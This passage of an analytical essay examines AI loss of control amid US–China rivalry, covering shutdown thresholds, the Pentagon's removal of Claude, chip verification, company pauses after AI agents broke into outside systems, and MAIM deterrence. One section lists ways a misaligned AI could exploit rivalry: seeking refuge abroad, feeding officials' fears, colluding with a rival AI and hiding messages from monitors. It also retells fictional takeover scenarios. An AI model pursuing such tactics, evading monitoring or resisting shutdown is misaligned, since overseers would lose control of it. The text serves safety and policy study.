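The example depends on the two disasters being of roughly similar size. If the harm from a runaway system were 100,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold for switching off when there is a rival would fall to 0.14 per cent, and a government should switch off on a slight suspicion. Rivalry therefore makes the most difference in the bounded cases that Stix and colleagues describe, where the damage is great but a lost war might be as bad. It makes much less difference to a government that takes human extinction seriously, although officials who find extinction hard to believe will not use the larger number.

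A government could also reduce *q* by keeping its shutdown secret, but then it couldn't warn the rival about a fault that the rival's systems might share.

### Three costs that grow with time

The longer an organisation uses an AI system, the more it loses by switching it off. More of its work comes to depend on the system, and the people who could do that work by hand move to other jobs or forget how. In exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps's small targeting team used Maven to match the work of a far larger cell, which it could not do if Maven went down. A rival also has more to gain from attacking a force that has just switched off a system it depends on, and more time to attack if the force takes longer to recover.

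Suppose the numbers above are for a four-week outage, in which the missing function causes a loss of 5 a week and the chance that the rival acts adds up to 30 per cent over the four weeks. The table keeps the weekly figures the same and varies only how long the force takes to get a substitute working.

| Time until a substitute works | Cost of lost function | Chance that the rival acts | Shutdown pays if the chance of loss of control is above |
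|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5 | 9% | 4% |
| 4 weeks | 20 | 30% | 14% |
| 12 weeks | 60 | 66% | 32% |

Waiting for better evidence can make things worse. While a government waits, its staff may lose skills they would need to manage without the system. If its estimate of the danger doubles from 10 to 20 per cent, but the time needed to recover from a shutdown grows from four weeks to 12, the estimate at which it would switch the system off rises from 14 to 32 per cent. The government is then further from acting than before, despite the greater danger it sees.

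A substitute that works within a week lowers the threshold about as much as a verified joint shutdown, and a government can prepare one without its rival's consent. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends something similar on a larger scale: that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and keep its options open, without trying to win or slow the race to advanced AI.

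Armed forces that buy AI so that they need fewer staff have little reason to keep the surplus staff as a reserve. Hegseth has also threatened to review the budgets of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI, which would discourage forces from practising without it.

### How long did it take the Pentagon to remove Claude?

In 2026 the Pentagon had to remove Anthropic's Claude, a model it relied on, although nobody claimed that Claude was out of control. Claude was the first AI model approved for classified American military networks. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, Hegseth set a six-month deadline for removing the company's products and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That label usually goes to companies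 suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report from March, describes early difficulties in replacing Claude. The head of RunSafe Security, a contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement for military use could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven because it contained workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in programs such as Excel. Others replaced Claude as slowly as they could, and some prepared to return to it in case the Pentagon and Anthropic settled. The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* quotes Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael as saying that Claude was "not just Outlook where you could delete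 it from your desktop".

Accounts of the removal conflict. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved "months ago". The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was part of Maven. Michael had a reason to present the policy as a success. The BBC's sources included contractors, several of whom were anonymous, and they may have seen only some of the systems.

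Removal missed the August deadline on either account. On the Pentagon's account it took about seven months, well under the estimated 12 to 18. The estimate may have been too pessimistic, or the department may have sped up its certification.

The courts settled the matter only late in the process. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a California judge ruled for Anthropic on wider federal restrictions on 27 August, and that an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one on 25 September. The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Claude.

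The case shows that a government can give up a tool its staff prefer, even during a war. But the government had months to do so and kept using the tool in the meantime, which would be unsafe with a runaway system. It also replaced the model with others from OpenAI and xAI, so it never found out how well its people could work without AI. Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake. Having several suppliers would shorten an outage if one company's model failed, but it would help much less if similar training methods had given all the companies' models the same fault.

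The dispute also raises the question of who would decide on a shutdown. A developer may be the first to find evidence that its model is misaligned, but the armed forces would suffer from losing it. Michael objected that Anthropic had built its own policy preferences into a product that soldiers rely on. He might object at least as strongly if a supplier suspended a model mid-campaign, even for safety reasons.

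### Stopping an AI that has already spread

Vermeer (2025), in the RAND publication *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers a much harder case, in which an AI that threatens humanity has spread, or is about to spread, to computers around the world. He examines three countermeasures that the United States might be able to use quickly and alone.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 of them, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Nobody knows how much equipment inside ordinary buildings would survive. The operation would also look exactly like the start of a nuclear war to other nuclear powers.

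Another option is to shut down the internet. The domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, relies on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. If all the servers stopped, most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Blocking the main routes for internet traffic would require control of many companies abroad. Shutting down the internet would also disrupt finance, public safety and military operations, and people would have to coordinate the rest of the response without it.

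The last option is to release another AI to hunt the runaway one. Vermeer calls this speculative and warns that people could lose control of the second AI too. He concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should coordinate before a crisis. He deliberately left out more local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would often do less harm.

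Once an AI has spread, rivalry therefore affects a state's ability to switch it off as well as its willingness. The United States can switch off its own targeting software without asking anyone, but it would need other governments to help shut down the internet, or at least to believe that an electromagnetic pulse over their territory was not an attack on them.

Governments also have no clear, agreed threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, according to another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). Developers and governments don't share a framework for recognising such an incident, and ordinary cybersecurity tools may not contain it. Containment may fail completely if the AI has gained significant resources before anyone notices. Somani and colleagues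 recommend a common definition, rehearsed procedures for raising the alarm and containment measures that developers can use quickly.

Agreeing on a threshold in advance would save time, but the right threshold depends on the situation. In the example, it is 2 per cent without a rival and 14 per cent with one. A government that adopted 2 per cent in peacetime might abandon it in a crisis, just when its officials disagreed most about the risks. It would do better to agree on what evidence should trigger a review, who has the authority to shut down each system and what will replace it. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) makes the general case for such planning, arguing that American leaders often foresaw the trends behind past crises but failed to plan for the worst results.

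### Joint shutdown as an assurance problem

Smith and colleagues found that players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises wanted China's help as soon as they suspected a runaway AI. If each side is worried about its own system, both could shut their systems down.

Suppose two governments each put the chance of losing control of their own AI system at 10 per cent. Leaving the system on then carries an expected loss of 100. Shutting it down carries a loss of 140 if the rival's system stays on, and 40 if both governments shut down and verify that the other has done so.

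| This government | Rival shuts down | Rival leaves its system on |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts down | 40 | 140 |
| Leaves its system on | 100, minus any gain from exploiting the rival's gap | 100 |

If neither government would gain from exploiting the gap left when the other switches its system off, they face an assurance problem. Each wants to switch its own system off if the other does, but not otherwise. A government should do so if it thinks the other is more than 40 per cent likely to do the same. If exploiting the gap would bring a gain of 30, that threshold rises to about 57 per cent.

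Once the gain is above 60, a government does better by leaving its system on, whether or not the other switches its own off. The problem then becomes the prisoner's dilemma that some writers use to describe the whole AI race. Verification alone can solve an assurance problem, because neither side wants to cheat if it is sure the other won't. In a prisoner's dilemma, the governments also need a way to punish cheating.

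The two rivals could reduce the risk by shutting down their systems in stages and checking each other's progress at each stage, so that neither is ever far ahead. But this takes time, which they may not have if one of the systems is already spreading.

### What hardware could prove

One proposal for checking a rival's AI is to build verification into the chips. In *Part III* of a series on this idea, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a small extra processor, sealed in with the AI chip, that could let others verify claims about what the chip has done and will do. If both countries' chips had one, each government could in principle confirm that the other's registered chips had stopped running a particular system.

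Both sides would first have to trust the chip's design. Observers have long suspected that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and China might expect the same of an American chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two processors, one made by each side, and locking the device if their results differ. This might raise the extra cost of security from 5 to 10 per cent. They also warn that a hidden flaw could let one side disable the other's chips. That side could then use a mechanism meant to support joint shutdown against its rival at the start of a war.

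Checks would catch large frauds much more reliably than small ones. Suppose inspectors examine one finished device in 1,000, a rate that Aarne and Petrie use as an example, and can always recognise a compromised one. If 1,000 devices are compromised, the inspectors have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. The chance is over 99 per cent if 5,000 are compromised, but less than 10 per cent if only 100 are. A state might also secretly make or stockpile chips without the extra processor. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body register chip factories and data centres, and they expect national intelligence agencies to look for hidden ones. They accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would probably remain.

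In a joint shutdown, a government that fears an attack during the gap needs to know that its rival is not running AI on a large scale, and such checks would be good evidence of that. But they would be poor evidence that a dangerous system was gone, because someone who compromised a single device might be able to copy a powerful model from it, and the copy could then run on unmonitored chips.

### Does restraint favour China?

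Dodge and Hochberg, who write for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, reject any agreement to limit AI. They argue that China would sign and cheat, while American courts would make American companies comply. China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it gains if everyone slows down. They also think verification is impossible, because the same model can draft a legal document or a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could see. They conclude that the United States must go "as quickly as possible".

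Their best historical evidence concerns punishment rather than detection. Other countries knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but did nothing effective about it. Perfect monitoring of AI chips would also fail if nobody was willing to respond to a violation.

The argument is weaker against a short shutdown than against a lasting treaty. A rival that cheats for two weeks gains much less than one that cheats for ten years. Dodge and Hochberg also say the Western lead in important parts of the chip industry could last five to ten years under strict controls, which suggests the United States could lose a few weeks and still be ahead. Those controls would require governments to track chips, cloud services and factories across the world. Smuggling and hidden use would undermine both the controls and a verified agreement.

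Moving faster also doesn't reduce the damage a runaway system could do. Dodge and Hochberg cite the o3 experiments as a sign that models may resist shutdown, but they don't explain how speed would help an American government stop a model that resisted.

President Donald Trump has nevertheless committed his administration to developing AI quickly. His 2025 action plan was called *Winning the Race*, and Vice-President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Trump's reported agreement with Xi on human involvement in major military operations limits how the two countries would use AI, but not how fast they develop it. An official who thinks any delay helps China will set *q* and *R* high in the shutdown calculation, and so will want very strong evidence before switching a system off.

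### The pauses of 2026

Two leading AI companies did stop some of their work in 2026 despite intense competition. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the pause covered reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold when it published the post on 18 August. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research from new security measures, and estimated that monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

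OpenAI had also slowed development of its Astra model because it feared the model might have critical hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had told the administration voluntarily.

Anthropic also paused some work after its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside computers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside organisations' hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and suspended riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI's disclosure in July had prompted the investigation that found the first three incidents. In April, before any of the incidents became public, Anthropic had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in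 more than 10 per cent of those environments.

These pauses disprove the strong claim that no developer in a race will ever stop, but they were limited. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's smaller training runs and its work on customer products continued. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after saying it was slowing the model down (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). A second pause began in September, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

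The calculation helps explain why the companies were willing to stop. They had strong evidence of danger, since their models had already entered other people's systems. Stopping took little away from customers, who could keep using existing products, and a company that falls a few weeks behind can usually catch up. The companies also risked lawsuits and the loss of customers if another incident followed. A government that suspects a fault in a secret military system during a crisis may have weaker evidence and more to lose by switching it off, and the public may never learn that it chose to keep the system on.

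Anthropic distinguishes between one company putting safety before speed and a whole industry slowing down together. It says an industry-wide slowdown needs coordination with governments and a way for outsiders to verify it, and it wants such a mechanism as soon as possible. It repeated its support for a verifiable approach in a later assessment of the incidents.

Verification is difficult even when a company cooperates. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. A rival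 government would probably have much less access.

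## Could a misaligned AI use the rivalry between states?

If one government wants to switch off an AI system, another may have reasons to keep it running. A misaligned system that could plan ahead might take advantage of this. Unlike a system with a secret loyalty, which serves whoever corrupted it, it would work with a government only because that government was useful for its own goals.

Such an AI could use the rivalry between states in several ways:

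- *Helping the weaker side.* It offers a trailing state research, intelligence or weapons designs in return for computing power and protection.
- *Finding refuge.* It gets a copy of itself into a country whose government won't help to shut it down.
- *Becoming indispensable to both sides.* If both governments depend on it, each fears what the other would gain from a shutdown.
- *Feeding fears.* As an adviser, it exaggerates the rival's strength or hostility, so that its own government gives it more authority.
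- *Bargaining with the rival's AI.* Two systems with different goals agree to support each other against both governments.

These methods would give the AI things it lacks, such as buildings, electricity, soldiers and legal authority. They also work well together, since a state that shelters the AI will probably come to depend on it. As early as 2016, the researcher Lukas Gloor suggested that an AI could send its source code to foreign governments, "ideally ones who have little to lose and a lot to gain", and promise to help them dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues quote him to explain why people might not be able to simply shut the AI down.

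### Why a trailing state might accept help

Suppose a trailing state expects to have 20 per cent of the influence over the world's future. An AI's help would raise this to 60 per cent if the AI keeps its word, or reduce it to nothing if the AI betrays the state. If *b* is the chance of betrayal, accepting gives the state an expected share of 60 × (1 − *b*) per cent. This is more than 20 per cent if *b* is below two thirds, so a government could think betrayal more likely than not and still accept.

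A leading state that expects 80 per cent never gains by accepting the same offer, because even an honest AI would leave it with 60. In general, a state that expects a share *s* without the AI and *h* with an honest one should accept when

*b* < 1 − *s*/*h*.

| Expected share without the AI | Share with an honest AI | Accepting pays if the chance of betrayal is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 92% |
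| 20% | 60% | 67% |
| 20% | 30% | 33% |
| 80% | 60% | never |
| 80% | 100% | 20% |

The calculation assumes that losing everything is only 20 points worse for the trailing state than carrying on as it is. A government that thought betrayal would kill its people would want the chance of betrayal to be much lower.

Whether a state accepts an offer also depends on what its government believes, which the AI may be able to influence. If an AI adviser convinces the leading state that a rival's secret programme will cut its share from 80 to 20 per cent, that state will see itself as the trailing one. It may then accept an offer it would otherwise have refused.

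The AI needs only one government to say yes. If it approaches 30, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of accepting, there is a 79 per cent chance that at least one will.

The leading state could make a better offer than the AI. Suppose the chance of betrayal is 50 per cent, and betrayal would leave both countries with nothing. If the trailing state accepts the AI's help, it can expect 30 per cent and the leader only 20. If it refuses, the two states still have 100 per cent to divide. Any division that gives the trailing state between 30 and 80 per cent would leave both better off than if it accepted, so the leader would have to give up only a little over 10 points. But as in Fearon's model, a state that is pulling ahead can't easily guarantee that it will keep its promise later.

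### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues from history that an AI starting out in a single laboratory might not need almost magical technology to overcome the rest of the world. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. He took the Aztec emperor hostage and for a time ruled the capital through him. He made his final assault on the city in 1521 with about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

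Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war. He captured the emperor and issued orders through him, then allied with some Inca generals and ruled through puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about 1,000 European soldiers. Some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

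Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a far larger one with only modest advantages in technology and diplomacy. In his later *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. He applies this to AI by imagining a war between people who have AI advisers and people who don't. The side with advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are in charge.

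The conquistadors also fought among themselves. Cortés defeated a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro fought a civil war against other Spaniards. Kokotajlo therefore thinks AI systems could take over even while competing fiercely with one another.

### Disease, ships and the allies' own aims

Readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. Smallpox killed the Aztec emperor Cuitláhuac in 1520, a few months before the final siege. An epidemic probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac, and his death led to the civil war that helped Pizarro. Kokotajlo added a caveat limiting his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew it after reading three long histories.

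He was probably too quick to withdraw it. Even if disease had killed nine people in ten, the survivors would have greatly outnumbered the Spanish. But a society that has lost its rulers and most of its people can't use its numbers well. Afonso had no help from an epidemic, but he captured ports and did not try to conquer whole empires.

Ships are another partial explanation. Kokotajlo accepts that Portugal's better ships were important to Afonso's success, although Afonso also won many battles on land. In Mexico, 13 boats helped Cortés cut off the capital, which stood on an island in a lake, during the final assault. An AI that can copy itself between countries might have a comparable advantage in mobility, but this advantage would be technical rather than diplomatic.

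The most important objection for the comparison with AI concerns Cortés's allies. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk cited *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), by the historian Matthew Restall, to argue that local peoples were looking for allies against their enemies. More than 98% of Cortés's soldiers were local, so it is misleading to describe the war as a few Spaniards defeating an empire. After the conquest, the Spanish treated the Tlaxcalans, his most important allies, better than they treated other local peoples. They also left many local rulers in place and relied on them to collect tribute.

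If the allies had good reasons of their own to join Cortés, he needed less cunning than Kokotajlo suggests. Similarly, an AI might not have to deceive a government that already wanted what the AI offered. But allies with their own aims can also leave, as some of Cortés's did, so an AI would have to keep its allies satisfied until it no longer needed them.

Three conquests can't show how often such attempts succeed. Kokotajlo made one small test of his idea. He already knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted a similar case from the same period, and then found Afonso. But he was looking for successes. When asked about failures, he estimated that six to 12 other expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

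### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings. In the race ending, the rivalry between the United States and China helps a misaligned AI take over. The scenario is fiction and isn't evidence that such events will happen, but it is useful for seeing how one step might lead to another. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

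In the story, researchers at the leading American company find signs that its newest AI, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to keep using it, partly because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Agent-4 then secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. The Chinese leader, who fears both American dominance and misaligned AI, offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the Americans refuse because they are winning.

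By 2028 Agent-5 advises most senior American officials. It convinces the armed forces that China is building terrifying new weapons, and promises weapons that could counter them. China's AI tells its own side the same about America. American commanders overcome their unease about removing people from decisions, and both countries build up their forces.

Meanwhile, the two AI systems agree to support each other against people, although their goals differ. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, will replace them and serve both nations. The governments accept, but Consensus-1 pursues a compromise between the two misaligned systems' goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

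The rivalry predates Agent-5. The committee votes before Agent-5 exists, and the Americans would have had reasons to refuse the pause without its advice. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This is plausible for the early steps, in which officials hear what they already believe, but less convincing for the later ones, in which two governments hand control of their armed forces to systems that some of their own experts distrust.

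### An AI that changes sides

A follow-up to that scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), describes an AI that finds refuge with a rival and then offers its help to weaker states. Agent-4 again expects its developer to discover its misalignment. It could copy itself out of the company, but would then have little computing power and no powerful allies. Instead, it uses its role in the company's cybersecurity to let the next Chinese theft attempt succeed.

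China's AI, which is also misaligned, decides to cooperate. The two combine into a single system so that neither can easily betray the other. When the American government publishes test results suggesting that Agent-4 is misaligned, the Chinese AI encourages its own experts to doubt the results. Chinese leaders find it easy to believe that America shut Agent-4 down because it wouldn't support American dominance.

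China later freezes its copies of Agent-4 as a precaution, but by then the system has hidden other copies around the world. It makes itself publicly available and contacts the leaders of several dozen countries. It admits that they have reason to distrust it, but says they should distrust the United States more. As in the earlier example, the AI is making an offer to trailing states. America and China can refuse because they have AI systems of their own, but the other countries fear being left behind.

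The scenario also shows how rivalry can weaken a warning. If one country finds strong evidence that an AI is dangerous, its rival may suspect that the warning is a trick to make everyone else give up a useful system. The AI then only needs to encourage this existing doubt, which is much easier than hiding the evidence.

### Would rival AI systems side with each other?

Misaligned systems built by rival states would probably have different goals, and some people hope to control them by setting them against each other. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that this would fail. Very capable systems might reason similarly enough to predict each other's choices, or they might coordinate by hiding messages in ordinary text. They might also inspect each other's code and build a successor with a mixture of their goals, much like Consensus-1.

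The essay's simpler argument is that powerful parties often exploit weaker ones together, even if they hate each other, because they negotiate with each other faster and more often. In its example, a member of a small tribe tries to play two colonial powers against each other. The two powers meet constantly and soon work out what he or she is doing. Each uses the scheme as a bargaining chip, and eventually they make a deal that harms the tribe. People trying to play two AI systems against each other would be in the tribe's position.

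A commenter replied that some systems would be partly aligned. These systems would share an interest in protecting people and could form an alliance to do so, which the misaligned systems would have to oppose. If so, governments would gain a lot from partly successful alignment.

Some weaker parties in history did better than the tribe in the story. The Tlaxcalans dealt with two stronger powers, sided with the Spanish and gained from it for some time. They had bargaining power because the Spanish badly needed their tens of thousands of soldiers. Governments would similarly have some bargaining power over rival AI systems while they controlled the electricity, factories and armed forces that those systems relied on. They would lose it if machines took over the work of running and staffing these, as happens in *AI 2027*.

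A deal between AI systems would also require each to check that the successor had the agreed goals, which people don't know how to do for existing systems. *AI 2027* assumes that the AI systems have solved this problem by the time they make the deal. If they hadn't, each would have reason to fear that the other had hidden something in the successor's design.

### Bargaining with an AI

A government and an AI would also find it hard to trust each other. Goldstein analyses bargains between AI and humanity as a whole, but much of his reasoning applies to a bargain with one state. An AI whose abilities are growing quickly is like Fearon's rising state, whose promises nobody can enforce.

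Some bargains between an AI and a government would change which of them is stronger. Accepting an off switch would weaken the AI, for example, while permission to improve itself would strengthen it. Goldstein expects compromise on these points to be unusually difficult. They would probably be the main points in any state's offer of refuge, because the state would want a way to stop an AI that had come to it to avoid being stopped.

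Governments may also misjudge how strong the AI is. Goldstein thinks people are likely to be overconfident, because many don't believe an AI could be more than an obedient tool. A trailing state that shared this view would see no risk of betrayal and accept even a poor offer.

If the alliance broke down, the conflict might be hard to limit. Human enemies often spare each other's cities, partly because each has cities to lose. An AI may have no cities or civilians, so people would have nothing comparable to threaten or spare. In Goldstein's numerical example, each side does better by limiting the fighting only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. He also notes that the AI's data centres may be in human cities. If those cities belonged to a rival state, attacking the AI would also mean attacking that state.

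Goldstein comes closest to discussing rival states when he writes about states with weak institutions. These are more prone to civil war, and he suggests that AI systems could win such a war and form their own state. He proposes giving each AI system a strong national identity to make it harder for them to unite against people. This might have prevented the deal in *AI 2027*, but systems that identified strongly with rival nations could make a war between those nations more likely. He also suggests building AI systems that think in very different ways, which seems safer because it would hinder secret cooperation without encouraging nationalism.

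### Why the strategy might fail

States might unite against a common threat. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, players wanted China's help as soon as they suspected a runaway AI. In the example of the trailing state, both countries also do better if they can agree to keep the AI out. But the people involved may not see a threat as common, even when outsiders do. After the Spanish fled the Aztec capital in 1520, Aztec envoys asked the Tlaxcalans to join them against Cortés. The Tlaxcalans refused, having fought the Aztecs for decades and known the Spanish for less than a year.

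Governments might also discover the AI's secret dealings. If it approaches 30 governments and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting the contact, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one will. Approaching more governments raises the chance that one accepts, but also the chance that one exposes the plan. An AI that had experienced many safety tests might also suspect that a friendly foreign official was another test. Discovery would do less harm to an AI that had already spread, and in the AI Futures Project scenario Agent-4 makes its offers only after spreading.

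A sufficiently capable AI would not need allies or have to bargain with humanity. The danger from rivalry between states is therefore greatest while an AI is strong enough to be a valuable ally but too weak to take over alone. The length of that period depends on how quickly AI improves. Even very strong AIs might bargain with each other, as in *AI 2027*, if each was the only serious threat to the other.

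### Evidence from current systems

Current AI systems have shown some of the necessary abilities. In the Hugging Face intrusion, hundreds of supposedly isolated agents worked together. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The incident is also evidence of unauthorised cooperation between agents. But these agents were built with one company's models, were taking part in the same exercise, and did not seem to want political power. Cooperation between the AI systems of two hostile states would be very different.

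AI systems can also be very persuasive. Rendall and colleagues cite *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), in which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. A charity donor risks much less than a minister who shelters a foreign AI, so these results don't show that an AI could win over a government. The models in Payne's nuclear tournament misled their opponents, but they did so on behalf of the countries they were playing.

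None of this shows a current system seeking protection from a foreign government, frightening two governments to gain power, or making a deal with a rival state's AI. Rendall and colleagues base the claim that an AI would approach foreign governments on Gloor's argument, not an incident. Kokotajlo relies on a historical comparison, and the two scenarios are fiction.

Researchers could test part of the idea by simulating rival governments advised by models that share a private channel, and seeing whether the models put their own interests first. Bad behaviour would be a useful warning, but good behaviour would be less reassuring because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, leading models can often tell that they are being tested and sometimes change what they do.

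## Can deterrence between states prevent loss of control?

Deterrence means discouraging an action by threatening to punish it or make it fail. It works only on someone who notices the threat, believes it and can still choose differently. A government deciding whether to build a dangerous AI system can do all three. A system that has already escaped may not be deterred. Threatening to bomb a data centre would have little effect on an AI with copies elsewhere, and its former owners can't obey a demand to stop it. Deterrence can therefore reduce the risk of loss of control mainly by preventing or delaying the project that would lead to it.

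A government that dismisses warnings about misaligned AI may still give up a project if it believes a rival's threat to wreck it. The rival has to show that it is willing and able to attack, but it doesn't have to prove that the system is dangerous.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (a founder of Scale AI) proposed a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a state has a reason to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence whether or not the rival can control the system. A rival in control could develop weapons that overwhelm everyone else, perhaps even their nuclear deterrents, while a loss of control would threaten every country. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal and add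 that the threat of losing control would alarm even a state's allies.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states should above all deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. The paper describes this as the most likely route to a decisive lead and says it could also lead to loss of control. Under its proposal, a state would first spy on a rival's project, then covertly damage its training runs, then openly attack it through computer networks, and as a last resort destroy data centres with missiles or other weapons.

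Hendrycks and Khoja believe that the incentive for sabotage exists whether or not anyone adopts their proposal, and their recommendations are meant to make it less dangerous. States would discuss which activities they consider intolerable, explain how they would escalate, avoid fortifying their projects in threatening ways, and eventually let rivals verify what the projects are doing. They would also build data centres away from towns, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja compare such attacks to American action against Iran's nuclear programme and call them pre-emption. Strategists would normally call them preventive, because the target isn't about to attack anyone.

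### Can states see a rival's progress?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would watch the wrong things. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to observe, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning more from the same data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations with its R1 model, even though the United States had followed Chinese AI closely for years. DeepSeek had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors.

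A state could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, or they might miss a new model design that did bring it close. In an example with invented numbers, a rival reaches the final stage of a project in one quarter out of 20, and intelligence agencies raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time in that quarter and 10 per cent of the time in any other. An alarm then has only a 32 per cent chance of being right, so a state that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about two times in three. A state that waited for better evidence might wait too long.

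Spying also creates suspicion, since a spy who can measure a project's progress can often steal its secrets. The target may then tighten its secrecy or spread false information to make its progress look slower. AI-assisted verification could replace some of this spying, but AI Frontiers pointed out in 2025 that it did not yet exist. Even a project's owner may not know what its systems are doing. After the Hugging Face attack ended, OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents were probably responsible.

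Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. The fear would indeed exist anyway, but a government that has prepared its attacks and publicly linked them to certain warning signs will find it easier to act on a false alarm and more embarrassing to ignore one.

### Can they agree on a line?

A developer could gain most of the speed of an intelligence recursion without starting one. If AI systems did 95 per cent of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would go 20 times as fast. The research would still not be fully autonomous, so a rival would have to decide whether to attack a project that had technically stayed within the limit.

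Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. But a rising share of automated research inside a company is much harder to notice than a power grid failure, so a rival could be uncertain both about where the line is and about whether anyone has crossed it.

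The critic David Abecassis argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections this takes months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if necessary. An earlier line would be safer, but it would also prohibit more research that is useful and probably harmless.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that deterrence works only if the main governments already share certain beliefs. A leader who thinks superintelligence is hype won't expect a rival to risk a war over it, and so may ignore the threat.

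### Would sabotage work?

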